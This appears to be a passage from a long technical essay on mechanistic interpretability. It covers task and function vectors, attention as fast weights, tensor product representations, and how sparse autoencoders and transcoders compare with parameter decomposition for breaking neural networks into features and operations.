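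Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, independently found something similar. They gave a model a prompt such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →" and recorded the whole residual stream at the last arrow, partway through the model, instead of summing selected heads. "Plum" was a dummy query, used to keep the question they would later test out of the vector. They then substituted the vector into a run that contained only a new query and an arrow. Across 18 tasks, this preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy that the models reached with examples, whereas they reached only 10–20% with neither examples nor a vector.

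Hendel and colleagues describe the model's answer as f(x; θ), where x is the query and θ is a vector computed from the examples. Statisticians would call θ a parameter of f, but here the network computes it during the forward pass, so it is an activation. Inserting a θ from another task can override the examples in the prompt. When the examples showed verbs changing to the past tense but the inserted vector came from a task that changes "go" to "going", 95% of answers followed the vector.

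There is strong evidence that some activations select a task, but much less that each task has one particular vector. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that effective vectors arise mainly at the colons before answers, so the model doesn't hold the task in this form throughout the prompt. Its researchers also could not get function vectors to work without examples on Google's Gemma 3 models. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) chooses heads by how far their output on a task departs from their usual output. In one comparison, only 2 of the 10 heads it chose were also chosen by Todd and colleagues' method. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) still calls it somewhat controversial which activations count as task vectors.

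### Changing the operation, the operand or the language

A function vector changes the operation and leaves its operand, the item it applies to, in the prompt. A related 2025 study changed each in turn in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as the model completed the equivalent of "the opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. The study used a method from its companion paper, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues' *Circuit Tracing*. This method replaces a model's MLP layers with transcoders and traces how their features affect one another on a given prompt.

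The researchers found one group of features for the idea of smallness, another for antonyms and a third for the language of the prompt. Together these led to "large" in the right language. The parts of the circuit that the three languages shared contained 27 features, of which 20 were active in all three. The researchers then edited one group at a time:

| Part | Edit | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
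| Operation | Suppress the antonym features and activate synonym features | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | Replace the features for "small" with features for "hot" | An antonym of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | Replace the features that identify the prompt's language | An antonym of "small" in the new language |

The synonym features came from an English prompt but also worked in French and Chinese. Editing the operation left earlier features unchanged and reduced the activity of later features that promote "large". In this example, the operation and its operand can therefore be varied independently, and both are sets of activations.

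Synonyms and antonyms are opposites in meaning, but their features don't point in opposite directions. Every synonym feature's read direction had a positive inner product with every antonym feature's read direction. Similarly, the byte for addition in a processor's code isn't the opposite of the byte for subtraction.

To change the operation, the researchers activated the synonym features at six times their normal strength, and the answer changed only once the strength reached about four times normal. The method cannot trace changes in where attention heads attend, because its transcoders replace only the MLP layers. This matters because the antonym features seem to produce "large" partly through such changes. The experiment therefore identifies activations that select the operation, but it doesn't explain how the model finds the opposite of a word.

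Language is also less separate than the table suggests, since English acts as a default output in this model. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) also changed the output language, but by editing a small set of features in the final layers, whereas the Claude experiment edited features in the first few layers.

### Attention as a memory made of weights

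A function vector selects an operation that the model's weights already make possible. Attention can do more, because it can compute an operation's weights from activations.

For each token, an attention head computes a key, a value and a query vector from the residual stream. It takes the inner product of the current token's query with the key of every token so far. The softmax function turns these inner products into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head uses them to take a weighted sum of the values.

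Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, worked out what happens without softmax. If kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value of token j, and q is the query, the output is

Σ vⱼ(kⱼ · q) = (Σ vⱼkⱼᵀ)q.

The two sides are always equal. On the left, the head scores each key and mixes the stored values. On the right, it first combines the keys and values into a matrix, then multiplies the query by that matrix.

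Suppose that one token has the key (1, 0) and the value 5, and another has the key (0, 1) and the value 7. The matrix is

5 × [1 0] + 7 × [0 1] = [5 7].

The query (0, 1) then gives 5 × 0 + 7 × 1 = 7. Scoring the query against each key gives 0 and 1, and multiplying the values by those scores and adding the results also gives 7. The numbers 5 and 7 are the weights of a small linear layer in the first calculation and stored values in the second. The output is the same either way, so it gives no reason to prefer one description, and replacing the 7 with an 8 changes a weight and a stored value at once.

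Researchers call the numbers in such a matrix fast weights. They are activations, because the network computes them while processing an input. The slow weights are the fixed matrices that turn each token's vector into a key, a value and a query. The rose and steak network stored its associations in the same way, by adding up products of sight and smell patterns, but a modeller set those weights in advance. According to Schlag and colleagues, networks trained by gradient descent have learned to write their own fast weights since 1991.

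Fast weights can also be overwritten, like the instructions in an early stored-program computer. If a later token stores 9 under the key (0, 1), simple addition gives [5 16], and the query (0, 1) returns 16. Schlag and colleagues instead have the network look up the value already stored under the key and write only a correction. With a full correction, the network finds 7, adds the difference of 2 and gets [5 9]. With two-coordinate keys, the memory can still hold only two associations without interference, because a third key can't be perpendicular to both of the others.

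Standard transformers keep the softmax, so the matrix only approximates what they do. In the example, the scores 0 and 1 become proportions of about 0.27 and 0.73, and the head returns 6.46 instead of 7. A longer query, (0, 10), returns 6.9999. Because each softmax proportion depends on all the scores, no single matrix can replace the stored keys and values for every query. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, explain that a transformer keeps a growing list of keys and values, while a fast-weight network keeps a matrix of fixed size. In both, the current contents of memory determine how the next query affects the output, and the trained parameters stay frozen.

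The linear case also helps explain why a task vector can fail. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that a task vector acts as a single example, made by blending the examples in the prompt. For example, a task might switch the case of a letter, with "a" represented as (1, 0) and "A" as (0, 1). Storing the examples a → A and A → a separately gives the matrix [[0, 1], [1, 0]], which swaps the two letters. Blending them gives a single example with input (1, 1) and output (1, 1), and the matrix becomes [[1, 1], [1, 1]]. Given (1, 0), this matrix returns (1, 1), which favours neither case.

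In general, a matrix built from one example sends every input along a single direction. It can swap two vectors x and y only if they both lie along that direction, which requires y = x or y = −x. Dong and colleagues found a similar failure in Llama-7B. Task vectors changed letters to upper case with 91% accuracy and to lower case with 99%, but scored only 55% on the two-way task, typically choosing the right letter in the wrong case. The model scored 100% when it had the examples in its prompt. In Llama-13B, adding one task vector to a prompt with four examples raised accuracy on two-way tasks from 67% to 70%, and adding several raised it to 73%. The proof applies to simplified linear transformers, so these results support the explanation for full language models but don't settle it.

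### Programming connections in 1986

Connectionists considered weights that change during processing well before transformers. *Psychological Processes*, part of the 1986 collection on parallel distributed processing, introduces two models of perception. One of them, a model of speech called TRACE, has fixed connections through which units for possible sounds and words support or inhibit one another. Because a word can start at any moment, the model needs a copy of the same units and connections for every slice of time.

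McClelland's model of reading, the Programmable Blackboard Model, avoids this duplication by using information stored in one part of the system "to set or program connections in another part". The structure that processes a word forms during reading, instead of existing in advance at every position. The collection also suggests this mechanism as one way for a network to handle clauses inside other clauses.

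McClelland and colleagues argued that knowledge lies in the connections and that using it is part of processing. Programmable connections add a step: knowledge in one set of connections produces activity that sets the strength of another set. This activity is data for the part of the system that sends it, but acts as an operation in the part that receives it. Attention works similarly, although a transformer learns what to transmit through training.

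### Roles, fillers and bound variables

The matrix [5 7] can also represent the list 5, 7 if (1, 0) stands for "first" and (0, 1) for "second". The list 7, 5 then becomes [7 5]. Adding the items would give 12 in both cases and lose their order. Smolensky introduced this scheme in 1987 and called it tensor product representation. Each position is a role and each item is a filler. The network multiplies each filler's vector by its role's vector and adds up the products. As Schlag and colleagues note, roles correspond to keys and fillers to values.

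McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether trained networks develop this structure on their own. They fitted the formula

W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

to a network's activations, where fᵢ and rᵢ are the vectors for a filler and its role, ⊗ multiplies every coordinate of one by every coordinate of the other, and W and b adjust the result to fit the network's own coordinates. They then put the formula's output in place of the real activations and let the network continue.

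The most detailed tests used GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. With the best choice of roles, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the model's own accuracy on every task. The researchers also edited the activations by subtracting the vector for one filler-role pair and adding the vector for another. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the answer appropriate to the edited input 90.3% of the time.

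The programming task tests variable binding, the linking of a name to its value. Suppose a prompt defines the functions "change", which puts Q at the front of a list, and "alter", which reverses a list. It also sets x to the list U, C and y to the list S, M, V. The correct output of change(y) is Q, S, M, V. An edit that replaces the function should produce alter(y), which is V, M, S, and an edit that replaces the argument should produce change(x), which is Q, U, C. The function edits succeeded 95% of the time and the argument edits 96%. The function's name is a filler like any other, and researchers can swap it without changing the argument.

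These results bear on Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint that a node labelled "P and Q" has no parts. A network could have a separate, unrelated vector for each pairing, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". To test for this, McCoy and colleagues withheld certain pairings while fitting the formula and then checked its predictions for them. If the vectors were unrelated, the formula could do no better than chance on the withheld pairings, and with three of them in one input it would be right at most one time in six. On every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic, it did substantially better than chance on inputs with several withheld pairings. The model therefore seems to combine roles and fillers systematically.

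The researchers had to propose the roles themselves, however, and a good fit doesn't show that the network uses only those roles. Changing a word's role also worked much less well when they edited only that word's activations, because information about structure was spread over later words too. They didn't try to explain how the model builds these representations or how later layers read them, which leaves out the operations that make a function's name have any effect.

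### Why some operations stay in the weights

In the extended exclusive-or network, s = 1 selects exclusive-or only because fixed weights connect s to h3 and h3 to the output. Without h3, s would have the same value but no effect. Function vectors also depend on fixed weights, which is why they lose most of their effect when researchers add them too late in the network for the remaining layers to respond.

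In principle, a cleaner test is to apply a rotation Q to the residual stream that leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. In the rotated model, a function vector v no longer selects its task, except by coincidence, but Qv does. Whether a vector is an instruction to produce antonyms therefore depends on the model, just as whether the byte 0x41 is an instruction to add one depends on the processor.

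Activations also differ in how much of an operation they specify. An antonym vector works on words that never appeared in the examples, so the pairing of "hot" with "cold" must come from the model's weights rather than the vector. The matrix [5 7] specifies its linear operation completely, since its two entries determine the output for every query. But fixed matrices still produce the keys, values and queries, and the architecture does the multiplying and adding.

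Another network could generate those fixed matrices too, as activations, but it would need weights of its own. As with Carroll's Tortoise and chains of interpreters, the regress has to end somewhere, so every forward pass includes some operations that the network performs without representing them.

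## Should a network be broken into features or into operations?

A researcher who takes a trained network apart can start from its activations and look for features, or start from its weights and look for operations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, call these approaches "activations-first" and "parameters-first". The main methods differ in what they take apart and in what their training rewards:

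| Method | What it takes apart | What its training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | One layer's activations | Rebuilding the activations from few features |
| Transcoder | The step from a layer's input to its output | Predicting the output with few features |
| Jacobian sparse autoencoders (a linked pair) | The activations on both sides of a layer | Rebuilding both from few features, with few connections between them |
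| Parameter decomposition | The weights | Keeping the network's final output the same with few parts of the weights |

### The case for finding variables first

Olah argues for starting with variables because a weight can't be interpreted until one knows what it connects. Some people expect modularity to matter more, since programmers rely on dividing code into functions. Olah replied that a program written as one giant function might be hard to understand, but one whose memory wasn't divided into meaningful variables would be terrifying.

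Good features would also divide a network's computation into small operations. Once a researcher knows which activations represent windows and which represent cars, the weight between them can be understood on its own as an operation that counts windows as evidence for a car. If all of a network's features were understood, every weight could be read this way, and nobody would need a separate method for finding operations. This works only if the features a researcher finds are the ones that the network's operations use.

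### What activations alone leave out

A sparse autoencoder trains on a layer's activations without information about how later layers use them. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) cites the concern that such methods may miss structure in the weights that affects behaviour. These methods may also find structure in the activations that the network doesn't use.

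Suppose a layer represents coloured shapes with four perpendicular directions of length one, for blue, red, square and circle, so a blue square is (1, 0, 1, 0). Later layers read colour and shape separately, so the network uses two pairs of features. An autoencoder with four dictionary directions could find those pairs, and every object would then need two coefficients of 1, which sum to 2. It could instead give each of the four combinations its own direction, and every object would then need a single coefficient of √2, about 1.41. Both dictionaries reproduce every object exactly, but the coefficients for the combinations have a smaller sum, so that dictionary has the lower training loss however strong or weak the sparsity penalty is.

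With ten colours and ten shapes, the network would have 20 features, but an autoencoder with a large enough dictionary would learn 100, one for each combination of colour and shape. A researcher tracing how a later layer detects red would find ten connections instead of one, because each red shape would have its own feature.

An autoencoder can also miss a variable that a layer spreads over several neurons. A layer with ten ReLU neurons can approximate x² by adding up ten clipped lines. Three are enough to show the idea, because ReLU(x) + 2ReLU(x − 1) + 2ReLU(x − 2) equals x² at the whole numbers from 0 to 3:

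| x | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 4 |
| 3 | (3, 2, 1) | 9 |

The output step uses only the hidden layer's component along (1, 2, 2). An autoencoder trained on these four points would tend to learn one direction for each non-zero point, since each point would then need only one coefficient. Its features would be "x is 1", "x is 2" and "x is 3". All three are easy to interpret, but none is x². With ten neurons, the output step would ignore nine perpendicular directions, and the activations alone would not show which direction it uses.

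Here the output weights immediately show the right direction. It would be much harder to find in a layer of 40,000 neurons that computed 80,000 such functions in superposition, because the groups of neurons would overlap.

Activations also contain patterns from the data. If every input (x, y) happens to lie on a complicated curve, the activations will show a curve too, even in a network that treats x and y as unrelated.

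If readable features are a sign of learned computation, an autoencoder should find far fewer of them in an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers with the same average and spread as the originals, then trained autoencoders on both versions. A language model wrote a description of each feature from text that activated it, then used the description to judge whether the words marked in other examples were the ones that activated the feature.

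The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in smaller models. Scores fell close to chance only in a control where each occurrence of a word entered the network as a new random vector.

A random network still gives the same word a consistent starting vector, so it can still have features for single words. In later layers, the trained network's features responded to a wider range of words, while the random network's features still responded to only one word or a few. So autoencoders may well find learned features in trained networks. But the text alone can produce readable features, so readability is weak evidence that a network has learned to compute with them.

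### Modelling the step between layers

Transcoders model the layer's computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) points out that their circuits split neatly into terms that depend on the input and terms that don't. For example, if an earlier feature has an activation of 3, and the inner product of its write direction with a later feature's read direction is 0.5, the earlier feature contributes 1.5 to the later one. Only the activation changes with the input, so the transcoder has its own variables and operations.

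Those operations may differ from the network's. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) calls the move to transcoders a more radical change than researchers realized at the time. A poor replacement for a layer can give the right outputs for the wrong reasons and then give wrong outputs on new inputs, whereas a poor set of features for describing activations may be awkward to work with but still describes what the activations contain.

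Olah constructed a layer that returns the absolute value of each input, computed as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on random inputs found exactly these ReLU features. Olah then made 5% of the data a single repeated input, with 1 in its first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned a feature that responded to that input and produced the layer's whole output for it. Its features for the three places shifted so that they no longer responded to that input. The original layer doesn't treat the input specially, but the sparsity penalty is lower when the transcoder uses one feature instead of the three that the layer's own method needs.

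A feature that computes ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2) and writes the result to all three places would behave this way. It correctly returns (1, 1, 1) for (1, 1, 1). If the first input drops to 0.9, the layer returns (0.9, 1, 1), but the feature on its own returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

Olah described these results as very preliminary, and noted that a transcoder can't diverge far from the network in one step because each transcoder has to predict the true state of the residual stream. A cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen and colleagues used for circuit tracing, can diverge more because its features write to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that such a transcoder can replace a chain of steps with a sum of single steps. Suppose a network first computes "a and b", then combines the result with c. A transcoder could produce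 the same output for all inputs of 0 and 1 by computing ReLU(a + b + c − 2) directly, but it would omit the intermediate step "a and b".

The example with 0.9 suggests comparing Jacobians, which is a stricter test than matching outputs. A layer's Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At (1, 1, 1), each output of the absolute-value layer depends only on its own input, whereas each output of the memorising feature depends on all three. Olah removed the memorised feature by penalising differences between the two Jacobians during training, though some of the remaining features were still slightly off.

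Comparing Jacobians also avoids a problem with comparing weights. Rescaling a ReLU neuron changes its weights but leaves the layer's Jacobian the same. But Olah doesn't recommend matching Jacobians perfectly, because superposition probably adds small effects that nobody needs to explain.

In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used Jacobians to choose the features themselves. They trained one autoencoder on the activations entering an MLP layer and another on those leaving it, and added a penalty on the Jacobian between the two sets of features. With 32,000 features on each side, the full Jacobian would have about a billion entries per token, but only 32 features are active on each side, so at most 1,024 entries matter. Training the pair took about twice as long as training one ordinary autoencoder.

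The penalty made the connections much sparser with only a slight loss in accuracy, on models of up to 410 million parameters. The connections were also much sparser in trained networks than in randomised ones, so connections between features can reveal learned structure that readability scores miss. But the method depends on two separate dictionaries, and it describes connections between their features rather than the layer's own weights.

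### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition splits the weights into parts that add up to the original. In the more recent versions, each part is a matrix UVᵀ, where V is its read direction and U its write direction. Such a matrix is rank-one, meaning that all its outputs lie along one line. With V = (1, 1) and U = (0, 2), the matrix is [[0, 0], [2, 2]]. Given the input (3, 4), it reads 3 + 4 = 7 and writes 7 × (0, 2) = (0, 14).

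The 7 is the value of a variable, the sum of the two inputs, which this part computes and immediately uses. Each unit of operation therefore also defines a variable. The reverse isn't true, because we can know that a network uses the sum without knowing where it writes the result.

The weights alone don't determine how to split a matrix, as Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue in *Weights Read and Write Features*. Suppose the network's matrix also contains a part that reads the difference, with V = (1, −1) and U = (1, 0). The total is [[1, −1], [2, 2]]. We could instead split this matrix into its two columns, which are rank-one as well. The better split depends on the inputs:

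| Input | Parts needed, split by sum and difference | Parts needed, split by column |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 1 | 2 |
| (3, −3) | 1 | 2 |
| (3, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 4) | 2 | 1 |

For the input (3, 3), the difference is zero, so we can remove the part that reads it without changing the output. If most inputs resemble the first two rows, splitting by sum and difference gives shorter explanations. A parameters-first method therefore has to run the network on data to find out which parts it needs.

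The most recent full version of the method imposes four requirements:

- **Faithful to the parameters.** The parts add up to the network's weights.
- **Minimal.** As few parts as possible are needed for any one input.
- **Faithful to the mechanism.** Removing any combination of the unneeded parts, wholly or partly, leaves the output the same.
- **Simple.** Each part involves as little computational machinery as possible. Otherwise the whole network could count as a single part.

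#### From attributions to an adversary

Braun and colleagues' original version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, used gradients to estimate how much each part contributed to the output for each input. It then ran the network with the sum of only the highest-scoring parts and adjusted them to bring the result closer to the original output. Other training terms kept the sum of all the parts equal to the original weights and penalised parts that had a high rank or spread over many layers. This version did not include the requirement about removing parts in any combination.

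This worked on toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew, such as one that computes 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. But every part took up as much memory as the whole network. The researchers also had to choose in advance how many parts each input would use, and gradients can give a wrong estimate of what a part contributes.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed all three problems. They split each matrix into rank-one subcomponents, which take much less memory, and trained small networks to predict each subcomponent's causal importance g for a given input. An importance of 1 means that the output depends on it, and 0 means that it can go. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by

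m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays fully on, while one with g = 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1. The output has to stay the same whatever the random numbers are, and a penalty keeps g as low as possible. This method also worked on toy networks that the earlier one could hardly handle.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) extended the method to a small transformer and then to GPT-2 small. It decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and the other about Tiger Woods and golf. Suppressing one or two rank-one directions made the model much less likely to name the right sport. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete, so the edit affected only the step from athlete to sport.

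Random strengths rarely produce the most damaging combination of removals, so *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) adds an adversary, a procedure that searches for the strengths that most disrupt the output. Suppose one part adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a method that only removes them together would count both as unnecessary. The adversary would remove just one, changing the score, so the method has to count both as important.

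Requiring that any combination of unimportant parts can be removed also rules out decompositions that match the network's outputs without explaining it. For example, one could invent a separate part for each training input, built to give the right output for that input and labelled unimportant for all others. Switching on only the important part for each input would reproduce every answer but explain nothing about the network. This decomposition fails the requirement because partly switching on the other parts would spoil the answers.

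### What the method found in a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the adversarial method to a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into nearly 10,000 active subcomponents. On average, 205 of these were needed at each position in the text. One responds to the word "it" and another to a set of verbs that includes "to be". Many subcomponents in the attention layers are spread over several heads, so treating heads as the units would have split them.

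The comparison with transcoders depends on how each method is trained. When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers at once, their decomposition predicted text better than transcoders with a similar number of active parts. But their method trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train on one layer at a time. The advantage disappeared when both methods had the same training objective, though the decomposition did better on tests that differed from that objective. Its subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as ordinary transcoder features, provided the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

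The two methods differed more clearly in feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several narrow ones. Transcoders used nearly all the extra features the researchers gave them. The parameter decomposition used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents, whether it had half as many available as in the main experiment or four times as many. This is good evidence that the number of parts depends on the network and not on the dictionary size the researcher chooses. The parts themselves are less stable. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that full decompositions from different random starts had average cosine similarities of only about 0.5 between their best-matching directions.

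#### Editing by hand

If a subcomponent is one of the network's operations, changing its write direction should change what the network does in a predictable way. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent that responds to a colon or similar character at the start of an emoticon, but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They pointed its write direction towards the letter "o" to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects on other text.

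They compared it with LoRA, a common technique that trains a small addition to a model's weights. When trained on 10 examples, LoRA disturbed nearby text less than the hand edit did, but other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less than the hand edit did. They acknowledge that they cherry-picked this task because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with emoticons.

Vigouroux and Sharkey made a more demanding edit to a 12-layer model. They decomposed only the operations needed for two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers normally complete with "np" and "pd". They then swapped and rescaled the write directions of the subcomponents specific to each line, leaving the read directions unchanged. The edited model completed the numpy line with "pd" and the pandas line with "np", and its predictions on most other text barely changed.

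The decomposition was trained to withstand removals but not swaps, so this result is stronger evidence that the parts do what their directions suggest. But it is an easy case, because the model had memorised two short phrases. Restricting the data can greatly reduce the computation needed. In a separate test on the four-layer model, isolating the operations for CSS, the language that styles web pages, took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition.

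#### How much survives a stronger adversary

The full decomposition meets its third requirement only against a weak adversary. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage as a KL divergence, which is zero when the altered model gives the same probabilities for the next token as the original and grows as they diverge. They let the adversary take more and more steps to improve its choice of removals:

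| Steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts therefore matter a great deal. The researchers don't want complete robustness, because an adversary can add up tiny effects from thousands of parts that have nothing to do with the task. They don't know how much robustness is enough, but they expect better training could achieve substantially more.

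The decomposition is incomplete even without an adversary. Running only the parts with non-zero importance gave predictions about as good as those the original model made after 12% of its training computation.

### Graphs of influence and graphs of computation

Bushnaq and colleagues used the subcomponents to trace how the model closes brackets and chooses pronouns. They acknowledge that the results are attribution graphs, which record how strongly each part influenced others on one input. A computational graph would also specify the function connecting the parts, so someone could calculate the output without the original model.

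The exclusive-or network shows the difference. At (1, 1), an attribution graph would show that h1 raised the answer by 2, h2 lowered it by 2, and each input raised h2 by 1. Extending these influences linearly to (0, 0) would give an h2 of −1 and an answer of 2. In the real network, the ReLU sets h2 to 0, so the answer is 0.

Rank-one parts describe a network's matrices but not how several parts interact when they feed into one nonlinear neuron. Bushnaq and colleagues have only preliminary results on those interactions. They also point out that using few weights on an input is only a proxy for their goal, a short description of the computation.

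Graphs can also leave out parts of the computation. For the text "< u , v", the researchers found a graph of 14 subcomponents that correctly predicted the closing bracket when everything outside it was turned off, but it failed completely under the adversary. In the Alignment Forum post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they wrote that such results cast some doubt on the small circuits that other methods find.

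### Weights without labels

Olah's argument for finding variables first is also an objection to starting with the weights. The part that turned (3, 4) into (0, 14) adds two numbers and doubles the total, but we can't tell from its weights whether those numbers count apples and pears or measure two kinds of risk. The same weights could be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another.

This objection also applies to parameter decomposition, because researchers name subcomponents by looking at the text on which they matter, much as they name features. Braun and colleagues propose reversing the usual order by defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. By this definition, "cat or car" is a feature only if the network has a mechanism for that combination. The proposal gives a reason to prefer some features to others, but researchers still have to work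 out which property activates the mechanism.

Cao and colleagues respond by finding features and weight components together. Their method uses one set of sparse coefficients both to reconstruct the activations, as in an autoencoder, and to determine which rank-one components of a matrix are active. The active components have to reproduce the matrix's own output, which is easier to learn than the effect on the whole network's output. They also show that a transcoder is a special case of parameter decomposition in their framework, so the boundary between the two approaches depends partly on how one sets up the training.

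They compared the methods by asking a language model to pick out the one example in five that didn't belong to a component, a task where random guessing is right 20% of the time. For a matrix in Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B, their components scored 57% and the adversarial method's 22%. Removing their components also changed the intended features 6.7 times as selectively as removing random ones, while removing the adversarial method's was no more selective than random.

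These results suggest that the adversarial method doesn't yet scale well, but they don't show that the combined method identifies the network's operations more accurately. Cao and colleagues left out the requirement that unneeded parts be removable in any combination, because it gave mixed or worse results on their measures. Those measures assess how readable components are and how well they match features from a separate autoencoder, which favours a method that trains its components on features. Heap and colleagues' results on random transformers also give reason not to treat readability as proof of a learned mechanism.

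### Choosing by purpose

Features are usually the better unit for detecting a property such as the language of a text. A researcher can test a feature against labelled examples without knowing how the network computes it, and autoencoders already work on much larger models than full parameter decomposition does. Editing a network or predicting its behavior on unfamiliar inputs depends more on the operations, because a feature or transcoder can match the training data and still misrepresent the mechanism. For editing, someone who has plenty of examples and doesn't need to understand the change may still do better with LoRA.

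Some operations have no natural description as a list of features. In episode 41 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Lee Sharkey gave the example of a network that compresses its input, rotates the result and expands it again. Every input uses the whole rotation, so a good decomposition should return it as one part, however many features pass through it. Sharkey, who worked on all three versions of parameter decomposition, described representation and computation as related but "not a perfect duality", and thought the choice between them depends on which is more convenient at the time. Feature splitting suggests that the choice isn't only a matter of convenience, since the number of parts grew with the dictionary under one method but not the other.

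Parameter decomposition helps little when a network uses all its mechanisms on every input. Sharkey accepts that it might return the original network when applied to one trained on modular addition. A comment in the LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* makes a similar point about language model circuits that share a layer and are all active at every position. Researchers made more progress on modular addition by starting with the circles in the activations, though they then needed the weights and the individual neurons to work out how the networks add.
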